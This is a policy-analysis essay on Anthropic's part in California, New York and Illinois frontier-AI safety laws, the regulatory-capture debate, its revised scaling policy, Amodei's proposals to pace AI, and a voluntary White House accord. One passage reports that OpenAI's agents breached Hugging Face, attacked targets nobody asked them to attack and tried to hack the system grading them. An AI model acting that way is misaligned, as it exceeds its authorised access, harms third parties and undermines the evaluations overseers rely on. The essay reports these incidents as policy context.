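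In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency legislation, "helping to pass" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. That is believable for SB 53 and SB 315, though a company has reason to overstate its influence on laws it is proud of. But other people wrote these bills, and the New York Legislature passed RAISE without Anthropic's endorsement. Sriram Krishnan's complaint fits the California record better than Sacks's does, because Krishnan blamed AI safety organisations, and two of SB 53's three sponsors were such groups.

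### Whom the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording. The table draws on the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the Illinois Senate passed it. The California and Illinois penalties come from Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

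| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework and risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the framework from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
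| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Special charge | None | A share of the state office's costs | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

These thresholds divide companies into three groups. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, or trains a small model, has no duties under these laws. A company that trains a frontier model but earns $500 million or less must report serious incidents, publish a short notice with each new model giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to the third group, large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that neglects these duties cannot be fined under those clauses.

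Companies above both thresholds must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

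The laws leave the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. According to the staff analysis of SB 53, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the states have in effect made a practice from industry self-governance enforceable.

The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar, which weakens the complaint about fifty conflicting regimes, at least for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. A lab that meets the New York reporting deadline and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what California requires. The next state may not copy the same text, but New York amended its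 law largely to match California's.

### What compliance costs

A worked example shows how unevenly the cost could fall. It assumes that complying with all three laws takes a large lab 20 full-time staff at a total cost of $500,000 each, or $10 million a year, plus $5 million for the Illinois audit, the New York charge and outside lawyers. It also assumes that a smaller frontier developer spends $200,000 on its short notices and incident reporting. The company revenues below are assumptions too, except Anthropic's.

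| Company | Annual revenue | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its August 2026 rate | $65 billion | $15 million | 0.023% |
| Lab just above the revenue threshold | $501 million | $15 million | 3.0% |
| Frontier developer just below it | $499 million | $200,000 | 0.04% |
| Start-up that trains no frontier model | $5 million | $0 | 0% |

The start-up pays nothing because the thresholds exempt it. Without them, it would owe three times its revenue and would have to close. Sacks's argument about fixed costs would therefore be a strong objection to a law that covered every company, but it is wrong about the start-ups that these three laws exempt.

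A lab with revenue just above $500 million has the most reason to complain. It spends about 130 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as Anthropic does, and its compliance costs jump from $200,000 to $15 million when its revenue grows by only $2 million. This gives Anthropic a real advantage over its next serious challenger, but probably one too small to keep that challenger out, because a frontier lab has to spend far more than $15 million on computing anyway.

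The penalties are tiny for the largest labs. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size would hurt a large lab's reputation more than its finances, and the risk of one is unlikely to change how a rival competes.

### Which competitors bear the cost

The business associations opposing SB 53 complained that it left out small developers. In a joint letter printed in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The governor's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

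That letter is hard to reconcile with the charge that the law favours large companies at small ones' expense. The associations have large members, who would like their smaller competitors to have the same duties, so their argument may also be self-interested. But they had a point about safety, because a revenue threshold protects start-ups even though one of them might produce a dangerous model.

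Developers that publish their models' weights face more uncertainty. Yann LeCun's fear for open models applies fairly well to SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but poorly to SB 53. The framework that SB 53 requires has to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", which leaves a developer free to release them. The duty to report an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a company that cannot see how others use its model may have fewer incidents to report.

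The associations asked for a clause saying that developers have no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. They were right that this would have made the law clearer. The original RAISE Act went further than SB 53 here. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains that it also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final act omits this provision.

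Most of the large labs already had the documents that the laws require. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, and Senator Scott Wiener's office included Meta among those that had made voluntary commitments. The laws add the largest burden for a large company that trains frontier models but never set up such procedures, or that now wants to abandon them. This could be a rich firm in another business that has only recently begun training frontier models, because the threshold counts all of a company's revenue and that of its affiliates.

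The capture charge has some merit here. The exemption for small firms shows that Anthropic was not trying to burden start-ups, but the law could still favor some large labs over others. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. A law that requires what a company already does costs that company almost nothing, while a rival without those practices has to hire people and write policies. Economists call the deliberate use of this tactic "raising rivals' costs."

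Anthropic openly wanted something like this. It argued that without the law, labs would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that SB 53 would create "a level playing field". Anthropic and the public would both benefit, because a competitor could no longer save money by not disclosing its risks. In the example above, a rival starting from nothing would pay at most $15 million a year, which is too little to do much harm to Google or Meta.

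The laws may even put Anthropic at a slight disadvantage, because they penalise a company for breaking its own framework. A lab that makes many specific promises runs more legal risk than one that makes a few vague ones. Any large developer can reduce that risk by weakening its framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois audits don't address this, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and payment may not depend on the result.

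The suspicion that Anthropic prefers weak law is harder to dismiss than the charge that it wants to crush start-ups, because SB 53 required little that the company was not already doing. However, there is no sign that Anthropic used SB 53 to block a stronger law. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, the trade associations were pressing for a weaker one, and Anthropic supported the audits in Illinois less than a year later.

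The legislative findings in SB 53 also bear on the legitimization thesis. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but objected that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same words. Both legislatures used voluntary practice as a model for a law rather than accepting it as a substitute.

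### Capture and mandatory testing

Research on AI policy gives some reason to think that capture more often produces too little regulation than too much. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. The interviews don't establish that capture has happened, only that experts worry about it.

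Still, agenda-setting describes Anthropic's influence on the state laws better than "fear-mongering" does. Three states built their statutes around a published safety framework, a kind of document Anthropic had been producing since 2023. If legislators had started from a different idea, such as strict liability for harm, the laws might have cost Anthropic much more. The experts also worried about weak regulation, and legislators did cut the penalties and drop the audits from SB 53 and RAISE in the bills' final months. But in California they did so to satisfy the bill's opponents, who did not include Anthropic.

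Amodei's June 2026 essay strengthens the charge that Anthropic wants too much regulation, because he called for more than transparency. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

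A power to block new models is much closer to the control over entry that George Stigler described than a duty to publish documents is. There are several reasons to take the comparison seriously:

- **Coverage.** Amodei sets the threshold by computing power and mentions no exemption by revenue. A start-up that had raised enough money to train one frontier model could have to pass the same tests as Anthropic.
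- **Delay.** A company with only one model earns nothing while it waits for approval. Anthropic can go on selling the models it already has.
- **Discretion.** Officials can check fairly easily whether a company has published a framework. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" is a judgement, and companies with good lobbyists and technical staff are better placed to influence it.
- **Open weights.** Amodei wants developers of advanced models to have strong security that protects their weights, and wants the government to be able to reverse a release. Nobody can reverse the release of published weights. Depending on how Congress wrote such a law, it might prevent open release of the most capable models altogether.

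LeCun's fear for open models is a reasonable objection to this proposal, though it applied poorly to SB 53. After the essay appeared, Sacks complained about queues of models waiting for a government office, which is also a reasonable objection.

None of this shows that Anthropic proposed testing to keep competitors out. The most capable models would face the most scrutiny, and Anthropic makes some of them. A regulator with this power might also use it against Anthropic first. That June the government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the same administration had recently tried to drive the company out of federal contracting. Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would protect smaller rivals too. A firm planning to control its regulator would usually wait for a friendlier one, although an agency can outlast the president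 who creates it.

In October 2025, Sacks described Anthropic as if it had asked for something like the system that Amodei proposed eight months later. At the time, the company had endorsed a disclosure law with an exemption for small companies. Sacks may have guessed correctly where Anthropic was heading, but his account of what it had done by then was wrong.

Bruce Yandle observed that self-interested supporters of a law care most about its details. If Congress takes up mandatory testing, whether Anthropic supports or resists two provisions would therefore be better evidence of its motives than anything in the 2025 laws. The first is a deadline after which a developer could release a model that officials had not yet reviewed, which would limit the harm from delay. The second is public money to test small developers' models, which would remove much of large developers' cost advantage. Neither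 is among the elements that Amodei lists.

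## Whether Anthropic changed its position under attack

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known voluntary promise, and by November it wanted the government to be able to block new AI models, including those a company used only internally. Its actions after October 2025 don't neatly fit either of two ways an AI company might respond to political hostility. A company might stop lobbying and rely on its own safety rules, which Anthropic's opponents had mostly left alone, or it might conclude that moderation had won it nothing and demand stricter laws.

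### The position before the attacks

Anthropic was asking for binding rules well before David Sacks accused it of regulatory capture. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans that more than 16 frontier companies had agreed to follow, but added that governments "need to enforce the transparency of these plans". It also wanted governments to help measure the dangers of new models, with third-party evaluators doing some of the work. The California law it backed that September let the state enforce the transparency of safety plans, but gave it no power to stop a model.

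Anthropic's voluntary promises went further than that. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI policy research group GovAI, that the promise always had an exception. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. So the promise had begun to weaken a year before Sacks's post.

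### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises to publish safety goals for itself, which it says "are not hard commitments". The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

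Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but they cover only models that could, for instance, compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promises to hold such a model back if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close rivals can make that argument and it cannot match them. It does not promise to delay in a tight race against careless competitors, when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage and perhaps be most needed.

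All of this is voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models are. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if the model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information.

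Anthropic's board can change the *Responsible Scaling Policy* after consulting the trust, and the changelog in a later edition lists four more versions by 8 July. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework, but that is a separate document, so breaking a promise in the scaling policy would not necessarily be illegal.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the higher safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve, and there was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stressed competition. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

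Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five labs each contribute two percentage points to a total risk of catastrophe of 10 percent. If one lab stops, the risk falls to 8 percent at best, and it could even rise if a careless lab takes the lead. That is a fair reason not to stop alone. But if all five reason this way, the risk stays at 10 percent, even if they would all rather stop together. A rule that binds all of them would solve the problem, and Anthropic writes in the policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer.

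Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have alarmed governments in a way no written report could. They became more favourable on reflection, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credited it for admitting this openly. Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem was that no lab could be careful unless others were too, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was.

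### From published plans to a power to block models

Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026. Until then, the company and other safety advocates had supported measures such as transparency laws and export controls. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Eight months earlier, he had defended one of those laws against Sacks.

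His proposal for mandatory testing and a government power to block models went well beyond those laws. A government agency could run the tests or authorise and inspect private testing organisations. Either way, the rules would be binding, and a lab that failed could not overrule the result. He promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal four months after Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action. The people he thanked for comments on his drafts included Brad Carson, who runs that group's Democratic super PAC.

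Amodei explained the change by saying that the risks had become clear. He said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had removed any doubt that AI models matter to national security. He had earlier been reluctant to support detailed legislation because of Anthropic's experience with its own policy. He wrote that a fixed list of requirements could easily direct 95 percent of the compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest dangers. Legislatures usually can't rewrite such a list within months, as a company can.

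He also thought the politics had improved. He described policymakers as unusually open to action, partly because of a public backlash against leaving AI unregulated. By his account, then, he was responding to this opportunity more than defying his opponents.

### Slowing down together

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the industry had to slow the rate at which its models improved, though not halt training. He proposed three steps:

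1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would give outside experts, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of everyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. These would bind a company only if it accepted them or a government imposed them, and some kinds of agreement would need government support to be lawful.
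3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Such agreements would bind states, but no higher authority could enforce them, and Amodei acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult.

Only the first step took effect, and it was voluntary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. That is a stronger check than anything in the February policy. However, the only penalty for bad findings is embarrassment, and no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Karpf responded to the essay by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

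At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would make much of this compulsory. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), labs would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. The government could block internal training as well as commercial release, and every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators. There would also be a "speed limit", such as a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Amodei wanted a law because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wrote that one careless company would be enough to put the public at risk.

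*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces two other passages that bear on earlier disputes. In one, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In October 2025, when he was trying to calm the White House, he had stressed his preference for one federal standard over a patchwork of state laws. In the other passage, he wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause, which answers part of Erick Erickson's complaint that Amodei had ignored product liability.

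Anthropic took other voluntary steps at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this period could get longer. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

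He had some grounds for saying so, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of his newsletter on the industry, notes that Amodei called the new measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage.

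### What the attacks can explain

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helps explain Amodei's position in September, but it cannot explain why he asked for mandatory testing in June, because OpenAI did not disclose it until July. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic too. His other reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer.

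OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that events mattered more than the attacks. Sacks had not accused OpenAI of engineering state AI laws, and its president was a major donor to Leading the Future. Yet Sam Altman welcomed the September proposal, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement rare among competitors. In November OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Since OpenAI moved in the same direction without facing the attacks, the most likely causes are ones the two labs shared, such as more capable models and frightening incidents. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's own agents had caused the worst incident and OpenAI may also have been following Anthropic's lead.

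The February revision is more closely tied to politics, since Anthropic itself blamed the political climate. But its complaint, that Washington had made little progress on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness, would have been true even if Sacks had never mentioned the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the effort began months before October 2025.

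The new scaling policy was probably not a concession to Pete Hegseth, although it took effect on the day he met Amodei to demand that the Pentagon be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Hegseth objected to limits on military use, which the policy does not set, and Anthropic refused his demand two days later.

Competition is a better explanation. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic may also have had a financial motive. The Decoder reported that it filed a draft for its stock market listing in early June, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid a promise that could require it to stop making its main product. That is an inference from the timing, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

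The attacks probably influenced Anthropic's tone and political spending more than its position on regulation. Amodei's conciliatory statement of October 2025 responded directly to Sacks, and the company's gift to Public First Action helped counter a super PAC that opposed state AI laws. But Amodei still did not call for less regulation. In November 2025 he told CBS that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

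In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", but still thought voluntary action and binding rules were both necessary. Lawfare noted how often he asked legislators to spare smaller companies. This caution was not new, since Anthropic had taken much the same position on California's SB 1047 in 2024.

The attacks may have delayed the stronger requests until June. They may also have encouraged those requests, because after Trump's ban in February the company had less official goodwill to lose. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have asked for without the attacks, and its published documents do not settle the question.

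### More law and weaker promises

Sorted by subject, the changes look like this:

| Subject | Before October 2025 | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing its own development | A general promise, with an exception for unsafe rivals | Promises for a few situations, and one delay of at least six weeks | Weaker promise |
| Security against hostile states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry | Weaker promise |
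| Existing biological and chemical safeguards | In force | Still in force | None |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | No permanent access | Permanent access and a right to publish | Stronger, but voluntary |
| Government power over models | Enforced transparency and help with measuring risks | Mandatory tests and a power to block | Much stronger request |
| State laws | Preferred a single federal standard | A federal minimum that most state laws could exceed | Stronger request |

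A sympathetic reader could argue that Anthropic kept asking for more legislation while the government was trying to drive it out of federal contracting. The rules it wanted would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was secretly trying to prevent binding rules.

A less sympathetic reader could answer that Anthropic risks little by asking for a law nobody expects to pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation Congress enacted. By the time of the November essay, Democrats had also won both chambers and were promising to regulate AI, so Amodei was asking for something the next congressional leaders already wanted. By contrast, Anthropic could have carried out the pause without anyone's permission. It replaced a promise about its own conduct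 with a request that others might refuse, so the public has neither the promise nor a law until Congress acts.

Both readers describe the same argument, that one careful lab cannot make an industry safe. Anthropic used it in February to reduce its commitments, and Amodei used it in November to call for more law. The argument is reasonable, though it would also be convenient for a cynical company. It contradicts the legitimization thesis's central inference that good voluntary conduct makes law unnecessary. Amodei's proposed law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with 14 under Anthropic's own rule, which shows how far apart he thinks voluntary conduct and law are.

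## Whether industry self-governance gained acceptance

By December 2026 the White House was relying on AI companies to police themselves. President Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, and David Sacks had told the labs to slow down if they thought they should. The legitimization thesis predicts an outcome like this, but it also requires that the reputation of Anthropic or a similar lab helped bring it about.

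### Sacks's reply to the labs

In September, Dario Amodei asked the leading labs to slow down together. Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, welcomed the slowdown but rejected the conditions. Constantin's (2026) *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* reports that he told the two companies they were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was "for you to agree not to build it". He also questioned METR's independence. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him on government approval: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

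Sacks told an interviewer that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His position conflicted with most of what Anthropic wanted from government, which by then included mandatory outside evaluators and a power to block dangerous models. He and Amodei agreed that a lab worried about its own models should slow down, but not on whether anyone else should be able to force it to.

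His advice on antitrust law had a practical flaw, because one company can slow down alone for its own reasons, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may be illegal. Within about a week of Sacks's post, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, and the plaintiffs used that remark against him.

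A court may well dismiss the suit, but its existence shows that the labs did not invent the legal risk as a pretext for forming a cartel. Anthropic had already explained in February why it would not pause while careless competitors carried on, which weakens any reply Sacks could make that each lab should slow down on its own. Without some legal protection for joint action, Sacks was endorsing unilateral restraint, the kind the labs were least likely to show.

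### Product liability as a substitute for approval

Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer for harm that a defective product causes, so the labs would still answer to the courts under Sacks's proposal. A company would choose its own precautions and release its model without asking permission. If the model proved defective and hurt someone, the company would pay damages, and that prospect is supposed to make it careful beforehand. Start-ups would not have to wait for approval, which fits Sacks's complaint about rules that favour large labs.

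The idea also appeals to people who dislike Sacks. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article and counts Sacks among "the evil guys", agreed that liability was a key question. He thinks the history of Big Tech over 25 years is largely one of companies not paying for the costs they imposed on others.

Liability works much better for ordinary harm than for catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation when it listed its shares, has a model with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $15 billion on prevention. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, the lab could pay in full and this gap would disappear. Liability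 could not be enforced at all after human extinction, the worst case that safety advocates worry about.

American law on the subject is also unsettled. Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' breach of Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If they win, Sacks's claim that the courts already discipline the labs will look stronger. The European Union has gone further than the United States. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless.

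Sacks's objection that an approval system would replace liability became somewhat weaker in November, when Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Regulation and liability can work together, as they do for carmakers, who must meet safety standards and can still be sued.

Sacks accepted self-governance even though he did not trust the companies that would practise it, which he had just accused of wanting a cartel. *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'* (Rozen, 2026) reports that on 16 September he blamed public concern about AI on advocacy campaigns and media coverage. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he even suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation had evidently not reassured him. He thought binding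 rules were unnecessary because he believed that the danger was exaggerated and that markets and courts could deal with what remained.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later, self-governance became the White House's declared approach. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps for the companies, including setting up "robust internal controls", having an independent external auditor check whether they work, and creating a board committee to read the auditors'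 reports.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
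| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended and to stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are an obvious response to the summer's hacking incidents. But the commitments mostly concern setting up procedures. A company could meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor because, as Stan notes, there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The January standards are internal, and the board meeting is only an aim.

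Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise may sometimes count as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission. California could also fine a large developer for breaking the accord's commitments if the developer had copied them into the safety framework that the state requires it to publish.

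The voluntary route does have the advantage of speed over the existing statutes. Illinois will not require annual audits of frontier developers until 2028, while the six companies promised to hire auditors within three months of signing the accord. Someone who thinks the next year is especially dangerous might reasonably prefer a weak audit in 2027 to a compulsory one later. The case for the accord as a permanent replacement for law is much weaker, because the companies could abandon it when it became expensive.

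Some signatories presented the accord as temporary. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". If Congress codified the steps, the accord would have served as a first draft of binding rules, much as the labs' safety policies did in California. However, the text sets no date for codification, and Trump had said earlier the same day that the government would not support "guardrails" or other limits on AI development.

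At its first meeting, in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. Legislators would want both before writing a law, but both would also help the administration argue that it was already dealing with the risks.

### Whether officials were following Anthropic

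The accord resembles what Anthropic had been doing and asking for. Only weeks earlier, Amodei had called for outside evaluators in every frontier lab. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. These similarities do not by themselves show that officials approved of Anthropic's approach and asked other companies to copy it.

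Their public remarks do not support that conclusion. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" among the companies as a group, and neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Duball quotes him or any other official holding up Anthropic as the model. Nor did the administration otherwise treat the company as a trustworthy example. While inviting Anthropic to supervise itself, the government defended the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, a label meant for possible saboteurs. A federal appeals court had upheld that designation four days before the signing.

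Trump gave a different reason for leaving the work to the labs. He said frontier models are "very complex" and that it would be very hard for somebody from outside to get into them. This is close to the argument in The New Republic that AI executives gain power by appearing to be the only people who understand the technology. A reputation for expertise may therefore have helped the companies more than a reputation for responsibility. Anthropic has both, but OpenAI's or Google's reputation for expertise would have served as well.

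House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, also did not cite the labs' good conduct when he explained why Congress had not acted. He told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reports. A legislator whom the labs had reassured might still blame the pace of change. But disagreement in Congress held up AI legislation well before the accord, so it can explain the inaction without reference to Anthropic's reputation.

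Anthropic probably influenced the accord mainly by warning about powerful AI. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that Trump and the companies signed it as calls were growing for tighter guardrails on the technology. Amodei had been making the loudest of those calls. This is nearly the reverse of the legitimization thesis. A lab's warnings helped create demand for action, and an administration that opposed new law partly met that demand with a voluntary agreement.

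Amodei's signature still had some value to the White House. An accord on AI safety would have looked much weaker without the company best known for AI safety, and reporters would have asked why it was missing. Amodei limited the reassurance his signature gave by telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". But a voter who saw only the list of signatories could have concluded that even a company worried about AI's risks was satisfied.

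Anthropic's example may have had more effect on the other companies. On the day of the accord, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", and OpenAI had just halted the release of a new one. "Pacing" was Amodei's word, although OpenAI had strong reasons of its own for caution after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations.

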